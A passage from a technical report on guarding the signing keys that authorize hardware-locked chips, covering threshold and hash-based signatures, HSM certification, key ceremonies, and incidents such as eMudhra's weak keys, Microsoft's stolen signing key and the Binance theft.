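2. The coordinator sends every participant the message and the full list of commitments. Each holder checks them and returns a signature share: hiding nonce + (binding nonce × binding factor) + (weight × key share × challenge).

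The coordinator adds up the signature shares and checks the result against the public key. The binding factor is a number computed from the message, the public key and the list of commitments. It ties each share to one message and one group of signers. Without it, an attacker could forge signatures using a method that worked against earlier threshold schemes in this family.

Suppose holders 1 and 3 sign with the shares from the example and a challenge of 10, and that each holder's two nonces combine into one number, 20 for holder 1 and 31 for holder 3. Holder 1 computes 20 + 10 × 56 = 580 and returns the remainder after dividing by 97, which is 95. Holder 3 computes 31 + 10 × 83 = 861 and returns 85. These add up to 180, which leaves 83. A single signer with the whole key and a nonce of 51 would compute 51 + 10 × 42 = 471, which also leaves 83, so the chip cannot distinguish the two signatures.

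The method is secure if the holders received their shares safely, if fewer than k of them are corrupt, and if nobody can compute a private key from a public one. Under these conditions, it is secure even if the coordinator is also corrupt. Messages can be sent in public as long as the channel is reliable and each holder can tell who sent each message.

Those conditions protect against forgery but not against delay. Connolly and colleagues state that FROST isn't robust, meaning that a session produces a signature only if every chosen participant completes it honestly. If a holder returns a bad share, the coordinator can identify that holder by testing each share against its holder's public value. If a holder returns nothing, the others have to notice that the share is missing. In both cases they start again without that holder, which works as long as k others remain. An add-on protocol called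 ROAST automates the retries. A few failed attempts would delay a weekly authorization by minutes.

A coordinator could also stall or withhold a finished signature. The holders can avoid this by dropping the coordinator and sending everything directly to each other, which leaves the security unchanged.

Each retry needs new nonces. Suppose holder 1 reuses its nonce of 20 when the challenge is 13. It returns 20 + 13 × 56 = 748, which leaves 69 after division by 97. Anyone who saw both answers can subtract one from the other to remove the nonce, work out that holder 1's part is 56, and divide by the weight of 50 to get its share, 5. FROST actually uses two nonces, so an observer would need three answers instead of two. A holder could make this mistake by accident, for example by restoring a machine from a snapshot taken between the two rounds.

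The holders must also read what they sign. Connolly and colleagues recommend that participants check messages so that they don't become "signing oracles", which sign whatever they receive. If a custodian's officers approve whatever the coordinator's screen displays, the custodian has a quorum in name only, like the election trustees Benaloh and colleagues described.

Holders could partly restore public accountability by publishing their signature shares after each session, since anyone can check them. But a dishonest quorum can forge this record. If holders 1 and 3 pool their shares, they can work out the whole line, including holder 2's value of 65, and produce a record in which holder 2 appears to have signed. With separate signatures, two dishonest holders can't sign in the name of the third.

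### Flaws in threshold software

Petrie's main chip design checks ECDSA signatures, which FROST cannot produce. ECDSA multiplies the private key by the inverse of a secret random number. Holders who each have a piece of both numbers can't simply add their results, so threshold versions of ECDSA need extra encryption and proofs.

Attackers can exploit those layers if programmers leave out a check. In August 2023 Fireblocks, a company that sells custody technology for cryptocurrency, disclosed a group of flaws it called BitForge in widely used threshold ECDSA software. Some of the affected products did not properly check an encryption key supplied by another participant. One corrupt participant could supply a malformed key, extract the rest of the private key over a series of signatures, and then sign alone despite the k-of-n rule.

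A chip designer who wants threshold signatures should therefore consider a Schnorr circuit such as Ed25519 instead of ECDSA. Software using this simpler mathematics can still have bugs, and if every holder runs the same program, one bug affects them all. The FROST specification includes test values, so teams could independently write programs for different holders and check that they work together.

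Separate signatures avoid most of this. Each body runs ordinary signing software, never exchanges secrets or partial results with the others, and cannot expose the others' keys by its own mistake. For three institutions that sign once a week, a threshold signature would save the chip a few dozen bytes of storage and hide who signed, but Buterin's scheme requires neither.

### A public key that cannot change

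Petrie's design hardwires public keys into the chips, so the custodian must keep using the matching private keys for as long as the chips work. The people and institutions holding those keys will change during that time.

Holders can limit this problem because many different sets of shares belong to the same key. In *share refresh*, the holders jointly create shares of zero and add them to their existing shares. If the line for zero is 11x, the shares 5, 65 and 28 become 16, 87 and 61. The new shares 16 and 61 still restore 42. But a thief who stole 5 before the refresh and 61 after it gets 50 × 5 + 48 × 61 = 3,178, which leaves 74 instead of 42. With regular refreshes, a thief has to rob k holders between one refresh and the next, instead of one at a time over several years.

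*Resharing* moves the key to new holders. Holders 1 and 3 have parts of 56 and 83 that add up to the key. Each divides its part among the new holders as a dealer would, and each new holder adds up what it receives. The new group can have a different size and quorum. The public key stays the same, so the chips don't need to change.

Old shares are the weak point because any k shares from the same period still restore the key, no matter how many refreshes have followed. Fewer than k old shares can safely survive, so at least n − k + 1 former holders must destroy every copy, including backups. In a 5-of-9 scheme, five of the nine holders must do this. The same requirement applies to each new generation of holders. Nobody can prove that a copy no longer exists, although hardware that never releases a share makes secret copying harder.

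Resharing also shifts power in ways the chips can't detect. Any k holders can pass the key to a new group without telling the rest, so a disloyal quorum could set up a second custodian. If the rule is n of n, every holder must cooperate in resharing, so the others can't remove one that has turned hostile.

A botched changeover can destroy the key. In 2020 the security researchers Jean-Philippe Aumasson and Omer Shlomovits described a flaw in resharing software for cryptocurrency wallets that let one malicious participant make some holders switch to their new shares while others kept the old ones. If too few holders had matching shares, nobody could sign again. A custodian should make a test signature with the new shares before anyone deletes an old one, even though both sets then exist for a while.

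If a chip has three separate hardwired keys, a body that holds one of them cannot be replaced by a mathematical procedure alone. The body can hand its private key to a successor, but may also keep a copy. Otherwise, replacing the body requires either new chips or a delegation rule that the designers included from the start, under which a chip accepts a successor's key if certain existing keys have signed it.

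Such a rule has to specify whose keys those are. If the departing body must sign, the rule fails when that body has lost its key or refuses to leave. If the other two can sign without it, they can replace any body that casts a veto, so 3 of 3 becomes 2 of 3 with a replacement step added. Delegation also leaves the old key valid. The main version of Petrie's security block loses all stored data when the power goes off, so it could not keep a record that a successor had taken over, and anyone who obtained the old key could go on using it.

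A nested quorum can combine the two approaches. The chip would store three public keys, one per body, and each body would divide its private key among its officers. When its staff changed, a body would only need to reshare its own key, and the public could still see which body had signed. Replacing one of the three bodies would still be difficult.

### Quantum computers and long-lived chips

Every method described so far fails if someone builds a quantum computer large enough to compute the private key from the public key, no matter how many holders have shares or how well they guard them. The same attack would also break three separate keys of the same type.

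The danger begins only when such a computer exists, because forging an old authorization gains an attacker nothing. The risk therefore depends on whether chips that rely on the key will still be useful by then. Regenscheid (2026), presenting the plans of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says NIST proposes to discourage today's common signature methods, including ECDSA and Ed25519, after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. A chip sold in 2028 with a five-year working life would still be in use after the first date, and a key that designers reused in later generations of chips could still be in use after the second.

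Petrie recommends that some of each chip's security blocks use quantum-resistant methods, so that an attacker who breaks one method still can't run the chip. He also describes blocks that share a secret key with the authorizer and need no public-key cryptography. If chips used these blocks, the custodian would have to guard a secret for each one, and a secret unique to one block can't support a broadcast authorization.

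### Threshold versions of ML-DSA

ML-DSA is the main quantum-resistant signature method that NIST has standardized. Its smallest version has a public key of 1,312 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA, by Regenscheid's figures. At roughly one transistor per bit, storing it would add about a quarter to the 40,000 transistors in one of Petrie's security blocks. Storing a 32-byte digest of the key would avoid this, if the owner supplied the full key with each licence. The circuit that checks the signature would probably grow much more than the storage. Each signature takes 2,420 bytes, so the signatures for Petrie's 2 billion licences a day would total about 4.8 terabytes, or 4.8 megabytes per chip.

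Dividing an ML-DSA key between holders is harder than dividing a Schnorr key, for two reasons. First, an ML-DSA signer produces candidate signatures and throws away any that would reveal something about the key. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) gives the expected number of attempts as between about 4 and 5. Several holders have to run this test together without showing each other the rejected candidates. Second, ML-DSA depends on its secret numbers staying small, but Shamir's weights are usually large, such as 50 and 48 in a system that only goes up to 96.

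Researchers have found ways around both problems, but these have drawbacks. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) reviews earlier attempts. One approach hides the large weights under random noise, but its signatures grow to about 17 kilobytes, five times the standard size. Ringtail, published in 2025, is fast, but a standard ML-DSA checker rejects its signatures. Hardwired chips can't adapt to a new format, so a method that needs a special checker has to be chosen before the chips are made. The same paper identifies a remaining gap for quorums of 9 to 32, a range above a custodian's quorum of 2, 3 or 5.

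*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) presents a method for any number of holders that works with standard checkers. It also proves a limit on all compatible methods that reveal the sum of the holders' random numbers in a certain form. An attacker who collects about 2^30 (roughly a billion) signatures made with one key can compute that key. Collecting that many would take 20 million years at one signature a week, but about 13 hours at the 23,000 signatures a second in Petrie's assumptions. The method's security proof also holds only for a limited number of signatures per key. The paper is a preprint from the company that developed the method, so outside cryptographers still need to test its claims, but the billion-signature limit alone is a reason not to use this class of methods for per-chip authorization without first working out how many signatures each key would make.

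### NIST's threshold call

NIST is collecting threshold methods for public examination. In January 2026 it published a call by Brandão and Peralta for full specifications, open-source programs and performance measurements. Threshold versions of NIST's own signature methods must produce signatures that standard checkers accept, which a hardwired chip needs.

Each team had to present a preview before submitting. NIST lists 60 previews over three rounds, the last ending on 13 October. They include FROST, three threshold versions of ML-DSA called Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, and a threshold hash-based method called Haystack. The Mithril and TALUS teams reported that patents may apply. The original plan set 19 October as the deadline for complete submissions, but by 20 November NIST had not confirmed any deadline. It expects to publish a first report in about 2027, which may recommend further work.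 Neither the call nor RFC 9591 sets a standard, so a custodian choosing a threshold method in the next year or two would be doing so before the standards are set.

The call's security requirements are also too weak for authorization keys. Brandão and Peralta accept methods that let a corrupt participant abort the signing if availability isn't critical, but it is critical for an authorization key. They require a proof of security against an attacker who corrupts a fixed set of holders, but only a reasoned argument about one who chooses targets as events unfold, as an intelligence service would over several years. Teams must discuss how to recover from leaked shares but don't have to provide a method.

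### Hash-based signatures

An older kind of quantum-resistant signature fits a weekly broadcast well. It relies only on hash functions, which turn any message into a short digest that nobody can feasibly reverse. The private key is a set of one-time keys, and a tree of hashes condenses their public halves into one short public key. With 1,024 one-time keys, a custodian can sign weekly for 19.7 years, and each extra level of the tree doubles that time. The chips stop working permanently when the one-time keys run out, so the designers should include many spare keys.

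*Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* (Cooper, Apon and colleagues, 2020) says these schemes are intended for devices that need a signature method soon, will last for a long time, and can't change method after deployment. Its example is firmware updates, but a chip with a hardwired key also meets all three conditions.

Using a one-time key twice is dangerous because each signature reveals part of the key, and which part depends on the message. Someone with signatures on two different messages from the same key can feasibly forge signatures on others. The signer must therefore keep an accurate record of which keys it has used, but restoring a backup also restores an old record. A custodian that lost its main device in week 300 and restored a backup from week 290 would start by reusing key 291.

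For this reason Cooper and colleagues require that the keys stay inside hardware that cannot export them, even in encrypted form. That rules out Petrie's recommendation to keep encrypted backups in several places in case the key is destroyed. After complaints about the ban, NIST began work on a revision that would permit export with safeguards, according to its *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures*, last updated in April 2025.

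A custodian can get redundancy without copying any keys by giving different devices different one-time keys under the same public key. One device might hold the first 512 and another the rest, so if the first were destroyed, the second could take over at once with half the original keys. A custodian that signs weekly can also reserve each key for a particular week, such as key 300 for week 300. Restoring a backup could then cause a key to be reused only if someone signed twice for the same week.

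These keys are hard to divide between holders. Brandão and Peralta don't expect an efficient general method, because computing hash functions jointly is slow. They think it conceivable to give the holders shares of every one-time key at the outset. That is a manageable amount of data for 1,024 keys. The quorum should then be large enough that any two quorums share at least one honest holder, who can refuse to sign a second message with the same one-time key. Two quorums of k out of n share at least 2k − n holders, so 2k − n must exceed the number of corrupt holders. Under 2 of 3, one corrupt holder could use the same one-time key to sign a different message with each of the other two, so a bare majority isn't enough. Under 3 of 4, any two quorums share at least two holders, so a single corrupt holder could not do this. Alternatively, three bodies can each have their own tree and the chip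 can check three separate signatures, so no key has to be divided between institutions.

None of this would be easy to apply to per-chip authorization. At 23,000 signatures a second, 1,024 one-time keys would last less than a twentieth of a second. Larger, layered trees would last much longer, but every signing machine would need its own reserved set of keys and a record of their use that survived every crash and restart.

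## Generating and storing the key in secure hardware

Every signing method described so far assumes that a holder can use a private key, or a share of one, while keeping it secret. An HSM is supposed to generate the key and sign with it internally, release it only in encrypted form, and erase it if someone tries to break in. Even if the HSM does all this, the custodian still has to carry out key generation correctly and make sure that the correct public key ends up in the chips.

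### What a certificate covers

The main standard for HSMs is FIPS 140, which the United States and Canada administer together. Accredited laboratories test each product, and the two governments review the results. The current version, FIPS 140-3, has four levels.

| Level | Protection against someone with the device in hand |
|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary commercial construction |
| 2 | seals or coatings that show signs of tampering |
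| 3 | the module erases its keys when someone opens a cover |
| 4 | sensors enclose the whole module and trigger erasure on a break-in from any side; the module also withstands abnormal voltage and temperature |

A FIPS 140-3 certificate applies to one module with one version of its firmware in one configuration. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) explains that the certificate doesn't cover the people who hold the operator cards, the software that sends messages to the module, or the ceremony in which staff created the first keys. It also repeats an HSM sales engineer's claim that over 90% of customers who buy certified modules turn the certified mode off. That figure is one salesperson's impression, but a custodian's auditors should check that the mode is on.

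Under the timetable in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, certificates issued under the older FIPS 140-2 moved to a "Historical" list after 21 September 2026. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), published that day, gives the same date. US and Canadian federal agencies may keep Historical modules in existing systems but may not put them in new ones. An international custodian could ignore this rule, though it would struggle to justify starting with Historical modules. New certificates stay active for five years at most, so if a custodian's chips last a decade, at least one certificate would expire in that time.

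Buyers who want quantum-resistant signatures have few certified HSMs to choose from. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records, of which only six were for HSMs that cover the new quantum-resistant algorithms. One American product line, the Luna T-Series, has passed NIST's tests for both ML-DSA and Leighton-Micali signatures, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation*. Leighton-Micali is a hash-based method, a type that suits a weekly broadcast. FROST is not a NIST standard, so keeping FROST shares inside certified modules would probably require special firmware and a new certificate, while separate signatures need only functions that HSMs already have.

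### Cards, backups and destruction

The DNS root key, the top key in the internet's system for authenticating domain names, is the best-documented example of a key kept this way. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), part of the non-profit ICANN, manages it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to insert their smartcards, one at a time, before the module will sign. The officers must come from separate organizations with no ties to ICANN or to Verisign, which runs the root with ICANN.

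The policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card and publishes it. The PIN therefore keeps nobody out, but no officer can lose access by forgetting it. The cards are protected physically, in safe deposit boxes inside the secure facility, and the officers hold the keys to the boxes.

IANA exports encrypted backups of the root key to two smartcards or backup modules for each facility. It splits the key that decrypts these backups into seven shares, any five of which can restore it, and gives the shares to outsiders. Someone who steals a backup would still need five shares to read it. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share, so IANA should discover a loss while enough shares remain.

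IANA's own staff carry the copies between facilities in sealed, numbered bags. If anyone loses track of a copy on the way, the policy treats the key as compromised and forbids its use. No key can enter service until every copy has arrived. Custodians of authorization keys should finish the same process before the chip design is final, while they can still discard a suspect key.

IANA retains a replaced key for 30 days, after which staff must destroy it at the next ceremony at each site. For an authorization key, the equivalent period ends when the last chip that accepts it is scrapped, because until then a leftover copy can still authorize chips to run.

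IANA also destroys old hardware on camera. The records of *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026), held in Virginia in April, include destruction certificates for two modules, and those of *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), held in California in August, include a certificate for two more. These certificates are good evidence that the four modules were destroyed, but they can't rule out an unrecorded copy of the key.

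### A private key of 4

eMudhra, an Indian company that vouched for the identity of websites, shows how a key can fail even though the HSM worked. On 30 April 2025, its staff generated 16 key pairs at a ceremony. The company told investors that it had used HSMs certified to FIPS 140-2 level 3, according to Business Today's *eMudhra shares plunge 14%, take three day fall to 34%; here's why*.

The keys were sound when the module made them. To copy them to HSMs in the United States and Europe, the company's engineers wrote a script that encrypted each key for transport and decrypted it afterwards. The company found that a bug in this script read eight of the keys back incorrectly, which created a second set of very weak keys (Mahadik, 2026, *eMudhra security incident*). Their labels resembled those of the strong keys, and staff used them by mistake when requesting certificates, according to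 The Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities*.

One of the private keys was the number 4, and the largest was 237. Proper keys of this type have 116 digits. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that anyone could have worked out the weak keys from the public certificates. Nobody reported them for almost 18 months, during which the company passed two annual audits. In NDTV's *eMudhra Security Lapse Raises Questions Over Audits, Cybersecurity Oversight*, Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation argues that invalid signatures on the company's lists of cancelled certificates in May 2025 were an early warning, and says that the company signed the lists again with the same weak keys.

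Google blocked the certificates in Chrome within two hours of the report, and no evidence of misuse has emerged. A custodian of chip keys could not block a weak key this way. If a foundry had built the public key that matches the private key 4 into a million chips, any owner who noticed could license those chips for as long as they worked.

A simple test would have exposed the error. The original module signs a message, and a separate computer checks the signature against the public key the organization is about to publish. A signature from the strong key would have failed against the weak one's public key. The custodian should also restore each backup to a module and run the same test, because backups can be damaged.

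### Creating the key in front of witnesses

The test shows that the private and public keys match, but not that the private key was hard to guess. No test of the output can show that, because numbers from a rigged generator look random to anyone who doesn't know how it was rigged. Certification hasn't kept bad generators out. The failures that 808bits lists in certified modules include ROCA, a flaw that made some keys feasible to compute, and Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that many cryptographers believe contained a back door.

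The custodian can guard against a predictable key by combining randomness from independent sources. Distributed key generation does this automatically because each holder contributes a secret, and nobody can predict the key if even one of those secrets was random and stayed hidden. Three bodies with separate keys don't get this benefit, so each would have to combine several sources when making its own key.

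Witnesses also need to know what software is running. For each ceremony, IANA posts the signing computer's operating system, a digest for checking that a copy is identical, the script, the logs and footage from three cameras. *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) shows that IANA also filmed the acceptance tests for new hardware before introducing a backup module in February 2026.

Outsiders can rarely inspect an HSM's firmware. But ServerNews' *Microsoft поделится Azure Integrated HSM с OCP для укрепления аппаратной защиты облаков* (in Russian) reports that Microsoft has published the firmware of the module it builds into its cloud servers, along with an independent audit. Published firmware helps a custodian only if witnesses can also confirm that the module in front of them is running it.

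A ceremony can reduce the opportunities to make extra copies of the key, but it can't rule them out. Staff can use a computer with no network connection or permanent storage, and witnesses can compare the module's record of exports with the number of sealed bags. A custodian could also buy more modules than it needs and let the witnesses pick which to use, although this wouldn't help if the manufacturer had tampered with all of them. Distributed key generation gives stronger protection, because a hidden copy from one module would contain only one share of the key.

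### Getting the public key into the chip

Petrie's design stores the public key in *mask ROM*, memory whose contents are part of the circuit's pattern. Petrie prefers this to writing the key after manufacture because it leaves less room for accidental or deliberate errors. The custodian sends the public key to the chip designer, who puts it in the layout files. The foundry, which manufactures the chips, turns those files into masks, the stencils for printing circuits.

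An attacker who replaces the public key with their own on its way to the chips doesn't need to steal anything from the custodian. The chips would accept authorizations signed with the attacker's private key and reject those signed with the custodian's.

The custodian would soon discover a simple key substitution, because the finished chips would reject the custodian's signatures. A more careful attacker would leave the real key in place and add a second key that the chips also accept, or change the rule to require one signature instead of three. The chips would then behave normally, but the attacker could keep them running after the decision-maker ordered a halt.

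| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| compare the public key in the layout files with the published one | a key swapped on its way to the designer | changes made at the foundry |
| run a finished chip on a test authorization | a missing or replaced key | an extra key |
| take finished chips apart and photograph the circuits | an extra key or a changed rule | alterations to only a few chips |

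The first check requires a trustworthy copy of the public key. IANA's policy requires staff to export the root's public key in a way that prevents substitution, and requires whoever publishes it to prove that they hold the private key. A chip custodian could publish its public key at the ceremony and invite the designer's engineers to write down the digest themselves. The engineers would then compare it with the layout files before the foundry makes the masks.

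For the last check, Petrie recommends taking apart a random sample of chips. If the attacker altered the masks, every chip made from them has the same change, so one chip is enough. If only a fraction f of the chips is altered, a random sample of m chips misses all of them with probability (1 − f)^m. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, which would be 1% of a million. Having a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip would then take a sample of 299. If 0.1% of the chips were altered, it would take 2,995. Photographing a chip's internal layers destroys it, so at an assumed price of $30,000 each, 299 chips would cost about $9 million.

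Inspectors would not have to examine every security block. An attacker has to defeat most of the blocks on a chip to use it, so if the alteration is in the blocks, the chance that ten chosen at random would all be unaltered is less than one in a thousand. The inspectors should take their sample from chips that customers have received, because a dishonest foundry could send the inspectors unaltered ones. Images may not show changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon, which can alter how a transistor behaves without changing its shape.

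### When the manufacturer leaves the market

IANA kept the DNS root key in Keyper hardware security modules, partly because they were the only practical product certified to FIPS 140-2 level 4. In April 2023, IANA announced that the manufacturer was leaving the business and had no successor product. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) says that a Keyper could not transfer a private key to another vendor's module. This restriction protects against theft, but it also meant that the key could not be used once the Keypers were retired.

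IANA was about to generate a new root key for use from about 2025 to 2029, and it went ahead to keep its options open. It also bought spare hardware security modules and looked into fitting new batteries. *Replacement of Root KSK Hardware Security Modules* (Davies, 2015), written when IANA was planning its first replacement, notes that the modules rely on batteries with an expected shelf life of ten years, of which the manufacturer guarantees five.

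By July, IANA's *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans for the Root Zone* was warning that IANA would probably abandon the new key, which it later did. IANA moved to another vendor, Thales, and generated a replacement key in 2024. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) gives 11 October 2026 as the date for the replacement to take over, three and a half years after the manufacturer's exit.

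The change also lowered the required certification level. The policy still accepts FIPS 140-2 level 4, even if the certificate is Historical, and now also accepts FIPS 140-3 level 3, including modules still under review. There was no other practical level 4 product, so IANA had to accept a lower level to keep the service going.

IANA could recover because the computers that check the root key can accept a new one. IANA's *KSK Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* calls for staff to make a temporary key in another HSM and publish it if both of its facilities are unavailable. If the chips held no spare keys, an authorization custodian that bought Keypers in 2022 for a ten-year key would have had to keep them working until 2032 without manufacturer support.

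Before the chip design is final, a custodian should test that it can move the key in encrypted form to another vendor's module. A thief could also exploit this transfer function, so it should require a larger quorum than ordinary signing. The designers could instead build a second public key into the chip and keep its private key in different hardware from the start. Resharing could also move a threshold key to new modules without exporting the whole key, but only if those modules support the threshold method.

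Such changes will happen more than once in a decade. Thales launched its next generation, Luna 8, in August 2026 (Thales 2026), two months before the root was due to switch to the key made on Thales's earlier devices.

### Flaws in certified modules

Researchers continue to find flaws in this hardware. In 2025, outside testers found that someone with physical access to certain Entrust nShield appliances could get past the tamper label and open the case without leaving evidence, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59693* (2025). Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025) says that the testers did not reach the HSM inside the appliance or its keys, and that the company has issued an update. Because an intact seal did not prove that nobody had opened the case, a custodian would also need cameras and access records.

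In January 2026, auditors used a laser to get a Tropic Square security chip to run unauthorized firmware. They reported that a protection built into the silicon still worked. The chip is a component rather than a complete HSM.

Another recent attack requires billions of signatures or decryptions with the key rather than a laser. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes research, still awaiting peer review in September 2026, that tried the attack on Thales Luna modules. The attack applies only to a basic form of RSA, and a custodian that signs once a week would never perform that many operations.

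In the most serious case, from 2019, two researchers at the security company Ledger found flaws in an HSM that let them remotely extract all its secrets and install a back door that survived firmware updates (Schneier, *Hacking Hardware Security Modules*). The HSM had a level 3 certificate, according to Sophos' *Researchers crack digital safe using HSM flaw* (2019).

A broadcast custodian can keep the module offline in a guarded room, which would have made all of these attacks much harder. A per-chip custodian would remain exposed to remote attacks like the one in 2019.

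A certificate covers only one version of the firmware, so a custodian may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a corrected version still awaiting approval. The wait can be long. Hurst notes that OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, released quantum-resistant algorithms 19 months before the certificate for its validated module was issued. The custodian should decide in advance who may approve an uncertified update.

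### Buying from several vendors

If three bodies use HSMs from three vendors, one flaw is less likely to give an attacker all three keys, but different brands can still contain the same code. In 2024 Yubico disclosed that a flaw in a library from the chipmaker Infineon affected several of its own products, including a small HSM, according to Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware*. In 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosures, reported flaws in reference code that manufacturers use to build the security chips in ordinary computers. So a buyer needs to know who wrote an HSM's cryptographic code and who made its chips.

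Using two vendors for the same key makes the key harder to manage. When IANA prepared to run Keyper and Thales modules side by side, it had to revise its rules on distributing, backing up, recovering and using keys. The two products make backups differently, one on smartcards and the other on dedicated backup modules. Each extra procedure is another chance for a mistake like eMudhra's, which happened while staff were copying keys between HSMs.

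The DNS root again depends on one vendor. Verisign, which holds a second key that signs the root zone every day, had also used Keypers and planned to switch to Thales on 1 July 2025 (Wessels, 2025, *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*). The two organizations hold different keys, so they could have chosen different suppliers.

Buterin's scheme works well with several vendors because each body has its own key and never has to transfer it to another body's hardware. Under the 3-of-3 requirement, though, a fault in any vendor's product could stop the chips. Each body would need spare modules and a tested way to replace its supplier.

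### What an HSM cannot check

An HSM signs whatever the required number of cardholders submit, whether or not the decision-maker approved it. Firmware could enforce some narrow rules, such as rejecting, for a weekly broadcast, a second request for the same week number or a request for a week far in the future. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Software Maintenance Procedure* (2025) indicates that the DNS root's signing policy is part of the software that sends requests to the HSM. Rules inside the HSM would be harder for a dishonest quorum to evade, but the custodian would have to pay for custom firmware and get it certified. Even then, if the decision-maker ordered a halt on Monday and three officers submitted that week's authorization on Tuesday, the HSM would sign it.

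## Theft of the key and misuse without theft

An attacker can get a valid signature against the decision-maker's wishes in three ways. In *theft*, the attacker copies the private key and can then sign anywhere. In *misuse*, the key stays in its HSM, but the attacker gains control of whatever sends it messages to sign. In *deception*, the attacker misleads the rightful holders about the message or the circumstances, and they sign it themselves.

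| | What the attacker gains | When it ends | Defence that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | unlimited signatures, made in private | when chips stop accepting the key | hardware that never releases the key |
| Misuse | signatures for as long as the access lasts | when the custodian shuts the attacker out | limits on who can submit a message and on what the HSM will sign |
| Deception | whatever the holders signed by mistake | when a holder notices | an independent way to read the message and confirm the order |

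A quorum helps against theft and misuse, but it gives no protection against a trick that works on every member.

### Theft: Microsoft's signing key

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, examines a theft that nobody has fully explained. Microsoft held a private key, created in 2016, for signing tokens, which prove to a mail server that a user has logged in. Anyone with a copy of the key could forge a token for any user. In May and June 2023, a group called Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, used a copy to read the mail of 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

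The key should no longer have worked, because Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft stopped replacing such keys altogether that year, after a major cloud outage linked to its manual replacement process, and it had no alarm to flag old keys. Microsoft had also intended the key only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let tokens signed with it open business and government mailboxes.

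The attackers had been reading mail for about a month when the State Department noticed on 15 June. Its staff had written their own alert, using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took until about 26 June to realize that the attackers had one of its keys. (The Board also says that Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, which does not fit that date.)

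The gap between the theft and its discovery was probably much longer. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses and nine months later still did not know how or when the group got the key. It suspects a 2021 break-in but has no specific evidence. If that is right, the group had the key for about two years before anyone noticed. In September 2023 the company announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory. It soon realized it had found no dump containing the key, but took six months to correct the statement. A custodian that did not know how its key was stolen could not safely create a replacement, because the thief might be able to take that one too.

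A chip custodian would be even less likely than Microsoft to notice that a stolen key was being used. Storm-0558 had to present its forged tokens to Microsoft's servers, which kept logs. Someone with a stolen authorization key could use it on their own chips without ever contacting the custodian.

Only some of the defences that the Board recommends for cloud companies suit chips. A custodian can keep its keys in isolated HSMs, log every access, and retain the logs for at least two years after a key expires, but it cannot replace a hardwired key every month. An offline chip also cannot check tokens against a database of those the issuer really made, as Google now does to reject many forgeries. The nearest equivalent is Buterin's optional proof that a signature has appeared on a public blockchain. A thief could still sign, but would have to publish the signature, which would reveal the theft.

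### Misuse: the Binance wallets

The largest cryptocurrency theft on record appears to have involved no copied key. On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from the hot wallets of Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange. Hot wallets are accounts whose signing systems stay online so that the exchange can pay out withdrawals. The Block's *Inside the largest crypto hack on record* (2026) reports that Binance's first findings pointed to an engineer's laptop and a service container, an isolated environment for running software. The company had not identified a leak of private keys. TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, concluded that the attackers had compromised the systems that sign Binance's transactions.

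That conclusion is provisional. Binance later found further breaches. At the start of November, it had promised a full report but had not yet published a root cause, according to NetNewsLedger's *FBI blames North Korea for record US$6.3-billion Binance theft* (2026).

The Binance attackers began work at least 36 hours before the theft. They tested their code on three wallets and prepared 50 signed authorizations in advance, so that one would still be valid when they needed it. MercoPress' *Hackers steal US$6.3 billion in crypto from Binance* (2026) reports that most of the money then left in about 20 minutes. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that Binance's partners helped freeze close to $3 billion within a day, but only because the issuers of some digital currencies can block stolen funds. Chip authorizations differ because nobody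 can freeze one after an offline chip has accepted it.

A smaller case from March 2026 had a similar weakness. Resolv, which issues a digital currency, kept a signing key in Amazon's cloud key service. According to Halborn's *Explained*, an attacker broke into that service and approved the creation of 80 million tokens for $100,000 to $200,000 of collateral. Whether the attacker copied the key or only used it made little difference, because the program that created the tokens accepted any amount the key had signed for. CertiK's *Resolv Protocol Incident Analysis* records a second unauthorized batch about two hours after the first, so Resolv had not shut the attacker out by then.

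For chips, the value of a short intrusion depends on the form of the message. A custodian that signs a separate licence for each chip, at 23,000 signatures a second, can make about 28 million licences in 20 minutes. Under Petrie's assumptions, 10,000 chips use 20 million licences a day. An intruder who seized the whole service for those 20 minutes could run a cluster of that size for only about a day and a half.

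A broadcast custodian is at greater risk because anyone can write the messages for future weeks in advance. An intruder with brief use of the HSM could sign the next 520 weekly messages and obtain ten years of authorizations, which is almost as useful as a copy of the key. This is most likely to happen during a genuine signing session, when the officers' cards have already unlocked the HSM and a compromised laptop can add extra requests.

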